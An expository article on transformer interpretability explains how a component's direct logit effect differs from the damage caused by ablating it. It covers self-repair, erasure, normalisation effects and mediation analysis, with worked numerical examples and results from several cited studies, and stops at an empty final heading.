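# Direct effect and ablation damage in transformers, and what their mismatch means for pre-registered predictions

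## How transformer components contribute to a prediction, and how ablation tests them

A transformer is a type of neural network that processes text through a series of layers, and almost all current large language models are transformers. Each layer contains many smaller parts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes mechanistic interpretability as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. Researchers in this field want to know what each part contributes to an output. They can calculate how strongly a part pushes towards the model's answer, or they can remove the part and see how much worse the answer gets. The two results often don't agree even roughly, because of how a transformer's parts connect.

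### From tokens to logits

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a raw score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary as a candidate to come next. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between logits matter. A token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable, and one whose logit is 3 higher is about 20 times as probable.

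Inside the model, each token begins as an embedding, a list of numbers from a learned table. The layers then modify these numbers. In the standard design, each layer has a block of attention heads followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP). *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains this design step by step.

Attention heads move information between positions in the text. At each position, a head computes a weight for that position and every earlier one, with the weights summing to 1. It then multiplies the weighted sum of the vectors at those positions by a learned matrix. The learned parameters that determine where the information comes from are separate from those that determine what gets copied.

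An MLP layer handles one position at a time and consists of neurons. Each neuron compares the current vector with a learned pattern and passes the result through a nonlinear function to produce its activation. It then outputs its own fixed vector, scaled by that activation. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and interpretability researchers still use heavily, has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and 3,072 neurons, for a total of 144 heads and nearly 37,000 neurons.

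### The residual stream as a sum

The usual way of picturing all this comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. A head or MLP layer does not replace the vector it receives. It adds its own output to a running total at its token position, and this running total is the residual stream. After the last layer the stream at one position is

r = e + C₁ + C₂ + … + Cₙ

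where e is the token's embedding and each C is the output of one component. A component, in the definition that Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, adopt, is anything that adds its output to the stream: an attention head, a whole MLP layer, or a single neuron within it. (One counts either the MLP layer or its neurons, not both, because the layer's output is already the sum of theirs.)

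Elhage and colleagues treat the residual stream as a communication channel that does no computing of its own. Researchers have adopted their terms and say that components "read" from the stream and "write" to it, both of which mean multiplying by a learned matrix. Whatever a component writes stays in the stream unless a later component adds something that cancels it. Space in the stream is limited because every layer shares it, and an MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

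Two operations turn the finished stream into logits. The first is the final normalisation, which rescales the stream to a standard size. In the version called RMSNorm it divides every entry by σ, the root mean square of all the entries, and then multiplies each entry by a learned constant. LayerNorm, which GPT-2 uses, also subtracts the mean first. The second operation is multiplication by the unembedding matrix, which holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. A token's logit is the dot product of its vector with the normalised stream. Because a dot product with a sum equals the sum of the dot products, the logit splits into one share per component:

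logit = (e·u + C₁·u + C₂·u + … + Cₙ·u) / σ

Here u is the token's unembedding vector, with the learned constants folded in.

For example, suppose a model has a two-dimensional stream in which the embedding is (0, 1), head A writes (0, 4), head B writes (1, 0) and an MLP layer writes (0, 2). These add up to (1, 7), which has a root mean square of √((1 + 49)/2) = 5. If the unembedding vector for "Mary" is (0, 5), then the logit for "Mary" is 7 × 5 / 5 = 7. The embedding contributes 1 of this, head A 4, the MLP layer 2 and head B nothing.

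A component's share in this sum is its direct effect, which many researchers call direct logit attribution. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) introduces direct logit attribution by stating that the final logit is a linear function of the summed layer outputs. That is exact only while σ keeps its value from the original run. But σ depends on the whole stream, so a change in any one component's output can alter the scale applied to all the others. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) therefore fixes σ explicitly before computing each layer's share.

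### Writing the answer, or feeding what writes it

Head B adds nothing directly to the logit for "Mary", yet it may still be indispensable. Suppose the MLP layer comes after head B and its neurons respond to the first coordinate, which head B fills. Without head B, the MLP layer might write nothing. More generally, Rushing and Nanda distinguish between a component raising the correct token's score directly and producing an intermediate result that later components use. The direct effect covers only the first.

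Both kinds of component appear in the best-studied case. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small continues a prompt like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the name that is not the subject of the last clause. They called this task indirect object identification (IOI). They generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and scored the model by the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. The difference averaged 3.56 across 100,000 examples, and the model preferred the right name in 99.3% of them. A logit difference of 3.56 makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

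Much of the task's appeal is its simplicity. The right answer is a single token, so scoring is easy, and an experimenter can vary the names or the sentence pattern in a controlled way. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives these as reasons for using the task again, on the same model, more than three years later.

Wang and colleagues traced the model's behaviour to 26 attention heads. They called the three heads closest to the output "name movers". At the last position in the sentence, these heads place an average of 0.59 of their attention weight on "Mary" and copy that name into the residual stream, which directly raises its logit.

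Four heads in earlier layers, the S-inhibition heads, also write at the last position, but they draw mainly on the second "John", and their output changes where the name movers attend. To show this, the researchers replaced the signal from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers with the signal from sentences with unrelated names. The name movers then attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary", and the logit difference dropped.

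Earlier in the network, duplicate-token heads operate at the position of the second "John" and mark that the name has occurred before. Their direct effect on the answer is exactly zero, because the model computes its next-token logits from the residual stream at the last position. As McGrath and colleagues point out, only attention heads move information between positions, so duplicate-token heads can affect the answer only through later heads.

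### Removing a part to learn what it does

Ablation measures a component's direct and indirect contributions together. A researcher replaces the component's output with something that carries no information about the current input, reruns the model so that every later component recomputes, and compares the new logit with the old one. The replacement may be zeros, an average, or the component's output on some other text, and the choice can change the result.

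Ablation has a long history in brain research, as both a method and a term. Verma and Kumar (2022), in *How Do We Connect Brain Areas with Cognitive Functions?*, describe how the French physician Pierre Flourens removed parts of animals' brains and observed which abilities they lost. Animals without a cerebellum lost coordination and balance. Paul Broca drew a similar conclusion from a patient known as Tan, who understood speech but could say almost nothing except that syllable. After Tan died, Broca found a lesion in the left frontal lobe and attributed the loss of speech to it. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) identifies ablation in neural networks as the same kind of intervention, in which researchers damage a region, look for a deficit, and infer that the region helped produce the behaviour.

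Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, borrowed the approach from neuroscience. They trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits with about 95% accuracy, then disabled its units one by one. Disabling one unit in the first hidden layer lowered accuracy by 44.5 percentage points, while disabling another in the same layer lowered it by 1.4.

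Artificial networks are much better suited to ablation than brains are. Genon, Reid and colleagues (2018) note in *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* that with a human patient, one can never rule out causes that predate the lesion, such as an earlier minor stroke. With a network, one can run the same input with and without the component, so the two runs differ only in the ablation and its consequences. One can also repeat the runs as often as one likes and inspect every intermediate value.

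Some of the old doubts about ablating brains also apply to neural networks. *Franz Joseph Gall on the Cerebellum* reports that Gall, a contemporary of Flourens, objected that losing a function after an ablation does not prove that the missing part alone was responsible for it. Inferring that a part has no role because its removal causes no deficit proved just as unreliable. Genon and colleagues recount that neuroscientists long regarded lesions as the gold standard for deciding whether a region is necessary for a function, but had to revise that view once they accepted that different brain systems can produce the same behaviour. Meyes and colleagues found a hint of something similar in their digit network, where disabling two units together reduced accuracy by more than the sum of the two separate losses, as would happen if each unit partly compensated for the loss of the other.

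### An expectation that fails

Ablating a layer can do less harm than its direct effect indicates, though McGrath and colleagues explain why one might expect it to do at least as much. Ablation removes what the layer was adding to the logit, and it also deprives later layers of an input they may need, which could break them too.

The second step is the weak one because it assumes that later components either carry on as before or get worse, which the architecture doesn't guarantee. The ablation alters the residual stream that every later component at that position receives, and this can shift each component's output towards or away from the answer. The ablation also changes the final normalisation.

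The IOI task supplied an early counterexample. Wang and colleagues removed all the name movers, the heads with the largest direct effects in favour of "Mary", at once, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads, which do not normally move the name to the output, had begun to do so. McGrath and colleagues also found a mismatch in a larger model, with 7 billion parameters, that was completing factual statements. For most prompts and layers, the direct effect was larger than the damage. Any such change after an ablation that restores part of the lost logit counts as compensation, whatever causes it.

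A head's direct effect can be a poor basis for predicting the result of ablating it. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the correct logit, and a researcher predicts that removing it will lower the logit by at least 0.5, but the measured drop is 0.2 (the figures are from an illustration by Rushing and Nanda). The measurement of the direct effect may have been accurate, but the prediction also relied on an unstated assumption that the rest of the model would not change in response to the ablation. It would also be a mistake to conclude from the small drop that the head never mattered, an inference McGrath and colleagues warn against. Conversely, a researcher who judged a duplicate-token head safe to remove because its direct effect is zero might underestimate the damage.

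Applying the same discount to every head's direct effect does not make the forecast reliable either. Rushing and Nanda consider the rule that compensation restores 70% of the direct effect of every late-layer head, but their measurements contradict it because the amount restored varies between heads and, for a single head, between tokens. Researchers face growing pressure to make such forecasts. Barez and colleagues report calls for interpretability research to produce falsifiable and reproducible claims. One way to do so is pre-registration, which means recording a prediction and its pass or fail rule before seeing the data that will decide it. A pre-registered forecast of ablation damage is always partly a forecast of how the remaining components will respond.

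## Direct effect and ablation damage defined, with the arithmetic that separates them

Causal inference, the study of how to establish and measure causes, has precise terms for distinguishing a component's own effect from the response of everything after it.

### Three effects of one change

Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, considers a drug that gives some patients a headache. Many of them take aspirin for it, and the aspirin may affect the disease or change how well the drug works. The drug's total effect is the difference in recovery between treated and untreated patients who take aspirin as they please. Its direct effect is the difference that remains when aspirin intake is the same with and without the drug. If a doctor prescribes one dose for everybody, Pearl calls the result a controlled direct effect. If each patient takes as much aspirin as they would have taken without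 the drug, the result is the natural direct effect, which Robins and Greenland had earlier called the pure direct effect, according to *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018). The indirect effect is the change in recovery when patients go without the drug but take as much aspirin as the drug would have led them to take.

McGrath and colleagues apply these definitions to a language model by treating it as a causal graph. Each component's output is a node, with arrows coming in from everything the component reads, and the logit is the last node. An ablation is an intervention on this graph, which sets one node to a chosen value whatever its incoming arrows would have produced. Let c be the component's normal output on a prompt and c′ the replacement. Let m stand for the outputs of all the other components in the normal run, and m′ for their outputs once c′ is in place. If Y(c, m) is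 the resulting logit, then

total effect = Y(c′, m′) − Y(c, m)

direct effect = Y(c′, m) − Y(c, m)

indirect effect = Y(c, m′) − Y(c, m)

These are natural effects because m is whatever the other components did on that prompt. They are hard to measure in patients because, as Pearl notes, one would have to test the same people both with and without the treatment. With a network, one can save m from the first run. In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) describe how to measure each effect of an attention head. For the total effect, they replace the head's output and let the model run on. For the direct effect, they run the model normally and swap in the replacement only after every later component has finished. For the indirect effect, they run the model with the replacement and swap the original output back in at the end.

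Not everyone uses the names this way. In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) uses "indirect effect" for the change in the output after replacing a component's activation and letting the model recompute. This name makes sense if the prompt is the cause and the component is one route by which it acts. If the component is the cause, the same number is its total effect.

### The direct effect as a dot product

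The direct effect has a simple formula because only one term of the residual stream changes. The stream at the last position is a sum of component outputs, so with m fixed, replacing c with c′ changes the sum by c′ − c. If σ, the scale that the final normalisation divides by, also keeps its value from the normal run, the logit changes by

(c′ − c)·u / σ

where u is the unembedding vector of the answer token. When the replacement is all zeros, this is −c·u/σ, which is the component's share of the logit with a minus sign. The share that one reads off the normal run is therefore exactly what the logit would lose if the component wrote nothing and the rest of the model did not react. Researchers usually quote the share itself, c·u/σ, as the component's direct effect, so that a positive number means a push towards the answer.

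A component at an earlier token position, such as a duplicate-token head, has a direct effect of zero because neither c nor c′ appears in the sum at the last position. Attention heads could carry the change to the last position, but the definition keeps them at their normal outputs. A head writes a separate output at each position, so the same head can have a direct effect at the last position and none elsewhere. McGrath and colleagues ablate a layer's output only at the last position, but Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues zero a head's output at all positions in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026). The damage then includes the loss of whatever the head was doing at earlier positions, which its direct effect excludes.

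In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) reserve the name "direct effect" for a calculation that recomputes the normalisation after subtracting the component's output, and they treat the frozen-scale figure as an approximation to it. The two figures can differ widely. In the two-dimensional example from the previous section, the stream is (1, 7), σ is 5, and head A contributes 4 to the "Mary" logit of 7. Subtracting only head A's output of (0, 4) leaves a stream of (1, 3). Its root mean square is √5, so the logit is 3 × 5 / √5 ≈ 6.7. Head A's direct effect is therefore 4 with σ frozen, but only 7 − 6.7 = 0.3 with σ recomputed.

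That gap is so large because a single head supplies most of a very small stream. But Baroni and colleagues still found that the two figures differed by an average of 49% of the typical effect size across the heads of GPT-2 small. The discrepancy vanished when they fine-tuned the model to run without LayerNorm. The frozen-scale version is useful because its shares add up to the logit, so we can account for the damage term by term.

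### Accounting for the damage

Papers also disagree about signs. McGrath and colleagues subtract the normal logit from the ablated one, so harm comes out negative. Gupta and colleagues subtract the other way round, and all figures from here on follow their convention:

ablation damage = logit in the normal run − logit after the ablation

Damage is the total effect with its sign reversed, so it is positive when the ablation hurts the answer and negative when it helps. The same arithmetic works for a logit difference, as in the IOI task, and for centred logits, which are logits minus their average over the vocabulary. Rushing and Nanda centre their logits so that a rise in all of them at once does not count as an effect.

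To see where damage comes from, calculate every component's direct effect twice, once in the normal run and once after the ablation, using the normal scale σ both times. The direct effects in the normal run add up to the normal logit. After the ablation, three things may be different:

- The ablated component contributes less than it did. Call the direct effect it has lost D.
- Later components contribute more or less than before, because the stream they read has changed. Call the sum of these changes, after minus before, Δ.
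- The model divides by a new scale, so the actual logit differs from the sum of the direct effects. Call this difference N, for normalisation.

Components that come earlier do not change. Subtracting the ablated logit from the normal one gives

ablation damage = D − Δ − N

Repair is D minus the damage, and therefore equals Δ + N.

The two-dimensional example can serve as a check. Suppose that removing head A leads the MLP layer to write (0, 3) instead of (0, 2). Head A's direct effect was 4, so D = 4. The MLP layer's direct effect rises from 2 to 3, so Δ = 1. The logit would be 4 at the old scale. But the stream is now (1, 4), which has a root mean square of √8.5, so the actual logit is 4 × 5 / √8.5 ≈ 6.86. N is therefore 6.86 − 4 = 2.86. The damage is 4 − 1 − 2.86 = 0.14, which matches the drop in the logit from 7 to 6.86.

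Gupta and colleagues use this identity with Δ split into two parts, one for copy-suppression heads, which normally push the answer down, and one for all remaining heads and MLP layers. They zeroed ten heads that retrieve the answer to IOI prompts in GPT-2 XL and found 0.97 logits of repair. The suppression heads supplied 0.32 of this by pushing the answer down less, other components supplied 0.51, and normalisation supplied the remaining 0.14. Repair can exceed the direct effect that the ablation removed. In Pythia-1B, removing 0.795 logits of direct effect from the retrieval heads raised the logit difference by 0.226, so the damage was −0.226 and the repair was 1.02.

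N is whatever is left over, so the identity holds for every ablation in every model and predicts nothing until someone says in advance how large Δ and N will be. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) make this point formally in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*. They looked for the heads through which a symbol's count in the prompt affects a model's choice between two answers. They write the output after an ablation as the normal output, minus the summed attributions of the ablated heads, plus a residual. If the residual shifts the measured effect by at most ε, the summed attributions predict the result of the ablation to within ε. Li and colleagues stress that a small residual is an additional assumption, which does not follow from the residual stream being a sum.

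### Three cases with numbers

Rushing and Nanda give the example of a head with a direct effect of 0.5 and damage of 0.2. The repair is then 0.3, provided that the replacement contributes nothing. We can't tell from these figures whether the 0.3 came from one later head, hundreds of neurons, or the normalisation alone.

In their second illustration, an early component adds x to a logit, and a later component that reads the early one's output adds −0.7x, so together they contribute 0.3x. Zeroing the early component removes x, but it also changes the later one's contribution from −0.7x to 0, because the output it reads is gone. Thus D = x, Δ = 0.7x, and the damage is 0.3x. If x is 2, removing a component with a direct effect of 2 lowers the logit by only 0.6.

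The result depends on the causal link between the two components. Rushing and Nanda point out that a third component upstream might drive both, with neither reading the other. The direct effects in the normal run would still be x and −0.7x, but zeroing the first component would leave the second one's −0.7x in place, so the damage would be the full x. Two models can therefore have identical direct effects and different damage, and measuring the direct effects more carefully would not distinguish them.

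In real models, some later components do oppose an earlier signal in proportion to its strength. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) varied the signal from one or two influential neurons in each of four models classifying statements as true or false. They tested 81 later directions, each a single neuron or a similarly small unit. The contributions of 68 changed roughly linearly with the signal, and 52 of those opposed it.

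In the third case, the damage exceeds the direct effect. Suppose an early head adds only 0.05 to the answer directly, but a later head needs its output to find the right name, as the name movers in GPT-2 small depend on the S-inhibition heads. The later head adds 2 in the normal run and only 0.4 when the early head is ablated. Then D is 0.05 and Δ is −1.6, and if the scale does not change, the damage is 0.05 + 1.6 = 1.65, which is 33 times the early head's direct effect. The repair is −1.6. Rushing and Nanda suggest calling such a result "downstream breakage" instead of self-repair, because the ablation makes the later components perform worse.

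Negative repair has a different meaning when the head's direct effect is negative. If a head has a direct effect of −0.5 and removing it raises the logit by only 0.2, the damage is −0.2 and the repair is −0.3. The rest of the model has still compensated, by pulling the logit back down towards its original value.

"Repair" is a somewhat misleading name for what the formula measures. Some papers, including *Counterfactual Graphical Models for Longitudinal Mediation Analysis with Unobserved Confounding* (2012), define the indirect effect as the total effect minus the direct effect. For an ablation, that difference is exactly the repair. It includes every effect that passes through later components or the normalisation, whether a backup head contributes more or a dependent head loses its input.

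### When the two measures would agree

Direct effect and damage would be equal if no later component read the output, the scale stayed the same, and the replacement had no direct effect of its own.

In a standard transformer, even a head in the last layer has an MLP layer after it. Pythia models run each layer's attention heads and MLP in parallel, so only the final normalisation comes after a last-layer head. Rushing and Nanda found that removing some of these heads in Pythia-1B still did less damage than their direct effects implied, and only a change of scale can explain that. An experimenter can prevent this change by reusing σ from the original run in the ablated run, but then the model no longer normalises its residual stream as it did in training.

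A replacement of zeros has no direct effect, but an average output or one from another prompt may still have a positive one. If a head's direct effect is 0.5 and that of its average output is 0.1, replacing the output with its average removes only 0.4. D therefore stands for the direct effect lost, which can differ from the head's direct effect. McGrath and colleagues took replacements from 15 other prompts and found that the ablated layer's remaining direct effect was close to zero on average but varied substantially between replacements.

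The two measures can also agree by coincidence, when gains in some later components offset losses in others. Rushing and Nanda suspect that ablating a head changes the direct effects of roughly 40% of the neurons in the final MLP layer by small amounts that largely cancel. So damage equal to the direct effect is weak evidence that the rest of the model did not respond.

### Erasure and self-repair

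McGrath and colleagues use two toy functions to show how a component can have a large direct effect and cause no damage at all. An input u sets a variable x equal to u, and the output is

y = x + f(x, u)

where f stands for a later component. The ablation sets x to 0. In the first version, which they call erasure, f = −x. In the second, self-repair, f is 0 as long as x equals u, and otherwise f is u.

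Let u be 3. With erasure, the output is 3 − 3 = 0 before the ablation and 0 − 0 = 0 after it. With self-repair, the output is 3 + 0 = 3 before and 0 + 3 = 3 after. Setting x to 0 while holding f at its original value would lower the output by 3 in both cases. The direct effect is therefore 3 and the damage is 0 in both, even though in the normal run x has no net influence on the output with erasure and produces all of it with self-repair.

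We can distinguish these two functions by the value of f in the normal run, which is −3 with erasure and 0 with self-repair, but not by measuring the damage. The erasing component only has to read x, while the repairing component has to get u by a route that does not pass through x, or it could not supply the right value once x is gone.

Mueller recounts an everyday parallel to erasure. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but would also have survived without the boulder. Similarly, a model's output may depend on a later component, and that component on an earlier one, without the output depending on the earlier one at all.

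### Why the total is not the sum of its parts

The total effect need not equal the direct effect plus the indirect effect. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when on a drug that works only in combination with aspirin. Suppose also that aspirin alone does nothing. Withdrawing the drug, which corresponds to an ablation, then has a total effect of one lost recovery. The direct effect, with the aspirin continued, is also one lost recovery, and so is the indirect effect, with the drug continued and the aspirin stopped. The direct and indirect effects therefore add up to two lost recoveries, twice the total effect.

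Pearl proves that, in general, the total effect of a change equals its direct effect minus the indirect effect of the reverse change. Here the reverse change is starting the drug. Its indirect effect is zero, because aspirin does nothing for a patient who is not on the drug. The formula therefore correctly gives a total effect of one lost recovery. In a linear system, a change and its reverse have equal and opposite effects, so the total effect is the sum of the direct and indirect effects.

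With σ frozen, the logit is a sum of contributions from c and m, so the direct and indirect effects add up exactly, however nonlinear the attention heads and MLP layers are. Their nonlinearity only makes m′ hard to predict. The normalisation alone makes the sum inexact, because the scale depends on c and m together.

In the two-dimensional example, the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect when the scale is frozen, but not when it is recomputed. At the frozen scale, removing head A has a direct effect of −4, an indirect effect of +1 through the MLP layer, and a total effect of −3. With the scale recomputed each time, the direct effect is about −0.29 and the indirect effect about +0.02, but the total effect is −0.14, about half their sum. Addition can also fail if the outcome is a probability instead of a logit. It can fail, too, if only some of the later components are counted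 as intermediaries, because the others may then combine the direct and indirect influences nonlinearly.

### Which measure deserves the name "importance"

Damage fits the ordinary meaning of "important", since removing something important should make the model perform worse. McGrath and colleagues consider this a reasonable definition and note that other researchers have proposed ablation as a gold standard of evidence. Damage counts contributions by every route, including those of heads that act only through other heads. It is also the right quantity for someone who wants to remove parts of a model so that it takes less compute to run. Pearl recommends the total effect for the corresponding medical question of how much the drug benefits the population given how people currently use aspirin.

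Ablation damage describes a model with a part missing, but researchers usually want to explain the intact model. McGrath and colleagues warn that ranking components by total effect does not fully reflect how the intact network computes, and that more important components may be more robust to ablation. A damage ranking could therefore put some of the main contributors near the bottom. Redundancy causes the same problem. If either of two heads is enough to produce the answer, removing one does no damage, and Mueller argues that interpretability methods based on such interventions will systematically miss causes of this kind.

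Direct effect avoids this problem because it does not depend on how the rest of the model would respond to an ablation. Pearl makes a similar argument about a birth-control pill that may cause thrombosis but also prevents pregnancies, which themselves cause thrombosis. The pill's total effect depends on how many women would otherwise have become pregnant, while its direct effect is a biological relationship that holds across populations.

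Gould and colleagues used direct effect to measure the importance of a "successor head" in Pythia-1.4B, an attention head that continues sequences such as "Monday", "Tuesday". They calculated what share of the head's reduction in the model's prediction error came from prompts where the next token continues a sequence. When they replaced activations with ones from random other texts, the share was 33% by direct effect, 30% by total effect and 5.8% by indirect effect, so choosing direct over total effect made little difference for this head.

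The choice matters more for a head like the one in the third case above, with a direct effect of 0.05 and damage of 1.65. Direct effect would put that head among the least important in the model. Direct effect can also overstate the role of a component that writes the answer. If a later component always cancels 70% of what an earlier one adds, most of the earlier component's direct effect never reaches the output, even without ablation. McGrath and colleagues accept that erasure makes direct effects hard to interpret on their own.

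Both measures count only effects on the final output, a restriction Mueller also questions. Earlier researchers had mapped how the small model Pythia-70M continues numbered lists. Their map included a feature (a pattern in the model's activations) that responds to sequences, but it didn't explain how the feature arose, because they had kept only the parts that affected the final answer. Mueller repeated the search with the feature's own activation as the target and found earlier features that detect particular numbers, then lists of numbers, then increasing sequences. He concludes that the components that affect a model's output may be enough for editing or pruning it, but that understanding how it will generalise also requires some of the components that matter only to other components.

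Rushing and Nanda leave open whether a head with a high direct effect and perfect repair is irrelevant, or important but compensated for. They think the answer often makes little practical difference when the aim is only to decide which components belong in a circuit, the small part of a network that performs a given task. A few components matter far more than the rest, so even a large fractional error seldom changes which ones are selected, except in borderline cases or where the repair is complete.

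A forecast of damage has no such margin, because it predicts the size of the effect. Direct effect and damage are different quantities, and calling both "importance" makes them easy to confuse.

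## How far direct effect and ablation damage diverge in measured models

Researchers have compared direct effect with ablation damage for whole layers, single attention heads and single neurons. In most of these comparisons, direct effect predicts the size of the damage poorly, although it does better for some kinds of head.

### Whole layers in a 7-billion-parameter model

Later work builds on the comparison by McGrath and colleagues, who used a 32-layer model from the Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts from Counterfact, a dataset of factual statements. Each prompt stopped just before the fact, as in "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", which should continue with "baseball". For each prompt, they calculated the direct effect of every attention and MLP layer on the logit of the model's top-ranked token. They then ablated the layers one at a time, replacing each layer's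 output with its outputs from 15 other prompts.

Direct effect and ablation damage correlated only weakly, except in the late layers. In earlier layers, a large positive direct effect on the "baseball" logit gave little indication of how much that logit would fall if the layer were ablated.

To find out why, the researchers recalculated the direct effects of all later layers after each ablation and added up the changes to get Δ, as defined in the previous section. For each attention layer, they fitted a line relating Δ to the layer's direct effect, with one data point per prompt. The slope is the fraction of the lost direct effect that later layers restore. It was roughly 0.7 at middle layers, where compensation was strongest, and stayed below 1 at every layer past layer 13, so ablating those layers still did some damage on average.

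The line fit best at layer 23, where it explained 92% of the variance. That figure measures how consistently compensation varied with direct effect across prompts, not how much of the loss later layers restored.

Even very regular compensation can make damage harder to predict from direct effect. Suppose that compensation equals 0.7 times the direct effect plus random variation, and that direct effect explains 92% of the variance in compensation. Leaving normalisation aside, damage is direct effect minus compensation. Its predictable part is only 0.3 times the direct effect, but all of the random variation remains. The correlation between direct effect and damage is about 0.82. If direct effect explained only half of the variance in compensation, the correlation would drop to about 0.39.

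The mismatch also depended on depth. Early layers had almost no direct effect, but ablating them did a lot of damage because they affect the prediction mainly through later layers. Very late layers had almost only a direct effect, since few layers remained to use their output or respond to its removal.

These results come from one model and one kind of prompt. Removing a whole attention layer is also a drastic change, because it takes out every head at once.

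### Single heads on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda suspected that smaller ablations might give a cleaner relationship between direct effect and ablation damage, so they ablated one head at a time. They tested several Pythia models, GPT-2 small and medium, and Llama-7B, most of them on 1 million tokens from The Pile, the Pythia models' training data. They replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text and measured the logit of the actual next token. McGrath and colleagues had used larger ablations and measured the logit of the token the model ranked highest.

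In Pythia-1B, many heads, including the last-layer ones already mentioned, had an average damage over the million tokens that was greater than zero but smaller than their average direct effect. The other models showed the same pattern in many of their later layers, with large differences between heads.

Individual tokens vary widely around the averages. Rushing and Nanda picked four heads in Pythia-410M and plotted each head's direct effect against the change in the correct token's logit when the head was removed, for 5,000 individual tokens. For two of the heads, one in layer 20 and one in layer 22, the logit fell by less than the direct effect on average. But there was hardly any repair on some tokens, and on others the repair exceeded the direct effect, so the logit went up.

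The other two heads showed no clear relationship between direct effect and damage. One of them, head 14 in layer 20, has substantial direct effects, so a lack of direct effect can't explain the missing relationship there. The researchers suggest that the rest of the model may compensate for almost all of the effect lost when this head is ablated. They chose the four heads by hand, so the plots can't show how common each pattern is, but the researchers report that many heads lack a clear correlation.

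A forecast of the average damage from ablating a head over many tokens could succeed even if the damage on any single prompt is nearly unpredictable. Also, a head that behaves consistently on one narrow set of prompts may not do so on ordinary text.

### What selecting the top 2% of tokens does

Most heads have a large direct effect on only a few tokens, so Rushing and Nanda also averaged each head's repair over only the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was highest.

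An invented example shows why this helps. Suppose a head has a direct effect of 1 on 2% of tokens and none on the rest. Removing the head does damage of 0.4 on the 2%, so the repair there is 60%. It also does damage of 0.01 on the other 98% by disturbing later components. Averaged over all tokens, the direct effect is 0.02 and the damage is 0.0178. These averages are nearly equal and hide the 60% repair, but selecting the top 2% of tokens reveals it.

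The selection also restricts the estimate to tokens on which the head has a large positive direct effect on the right answer. It excludes tokens on which the head's direct effect is negative or the head acts mainly through later heads, and these are the tokens on which ablation damage is most likely to exceed direct effect.

Selection may also increase the repair itself, making it larger in the top 2% than on tokens where the head contributes less. When one head strongly predicts the right token, other components probably do too, and their outputs point in similar directions. Rushing and Nanda argue that removing the head then shrinks the residual stream more than usual, so the final normalisation amplifies what is left.

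Averaging repair as a percentage of direct effect is also misleading, because the percentage can become very large when the direct effect is small. If a token's direct effect is 0.01 and the repair is 0.2, the repair is 2,000%, and a few such tokens can dominate the average. Rushing and Nanda therefore limited each token's percentage to between 0 and 100 when they estimated how much of the direct effect normalisation restores. This makes the average easier to read, but it counts overcorrection as exact repair and negative repair as no repair. A forecaster who relied on this average would miss cases in which damage has an unexpected sign or size.

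### Adding up thousands of small contributions

In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) divides models into much smaller components, counting each neuron separately and splitting each attention head into channels, typically 64. Like a neuron, a channel writes a fixed vector scaled by a single number. A model the size of GPT-2 small has 46,080 such components.

He studied eighteen models, six of his own and twelve released models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters, including GPT-2, Gemma-3 and Mistral. He left out the Pythia family because his method assumes that each MLP layer reads what the attention heads in the same layer have written, which Pythia's parallel design rules out. He also kept only predictions that the model gave a probability of at least 0.3.

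Contributions to a logit can be positive or negative, and at the level of individual components they mostly cancel. In the median model, the components pushing against the predicted token had a combined direct effect seven times as large as the net contribution of all components. In the baseline model, a newly trained network with the GPT-2 small architecture, the ratio was twenty.

The number of components that appear to matter therefore depends on whether their signs are counted. In the baseline model, the 53 largest positive contributors were enough to reach 90% of the net contribution. Ignoring the signs and requiring 90% of the total absolute contribution raised the count to 23,971. Across the twelve released models, the signed count ranged from 31 to 330 and the absolute count from 3,291 to 210,394. A ranking by absolute size also puts components with large negative contributions near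 the top, and removing those can raise the answer's logit.

Oskin tested whether direct effects predict damage by removing the top 4, 16 and 64 contributors to the logit in the baseline model. The logit fell by 42%, 50% and 47% of the amount predicted by summing their direct effects. He attributes the shortfall to the remaining components computing something different once the others are gone.

Halving every prediction would not work well for single components, even though the fraction is similar for all three set sizes. Oskin compared the share of a prediction that he credited to a component with the loss from deleting it, and found a correlation of 0.60. A straight line through such data would explain only 36% of the variance.

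Average ablation damage nevertheless rose steadily with direct effect. The average drop was about a third of a logit for components credited with less than 5%, about 0.8 logits for those credited with 5–15%, and over 2 logits for those credited with more than 15%. Direct effect was thus useful for predicting which components would do more damage when deleted, but much less useful for predicting the damage from a particular deletion.

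Depth again distorted the comparison, with direct effect overstating the importance of late components, which write more directly to the output. In the baseline model, the later half of the network received about twice as much direct credit as the earlier half, but removing the top 16 contributors from the later half changed 32% of predictions, compared with 29% for the earlier half.

Removing more components did not always do more harm. Oskin removed the top contributors from four models in sets of every size. On 11–28% of predictions, depending on the model, removing a larger set restored an answer that removing a smaller set had changed.

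### Raw logit or margin

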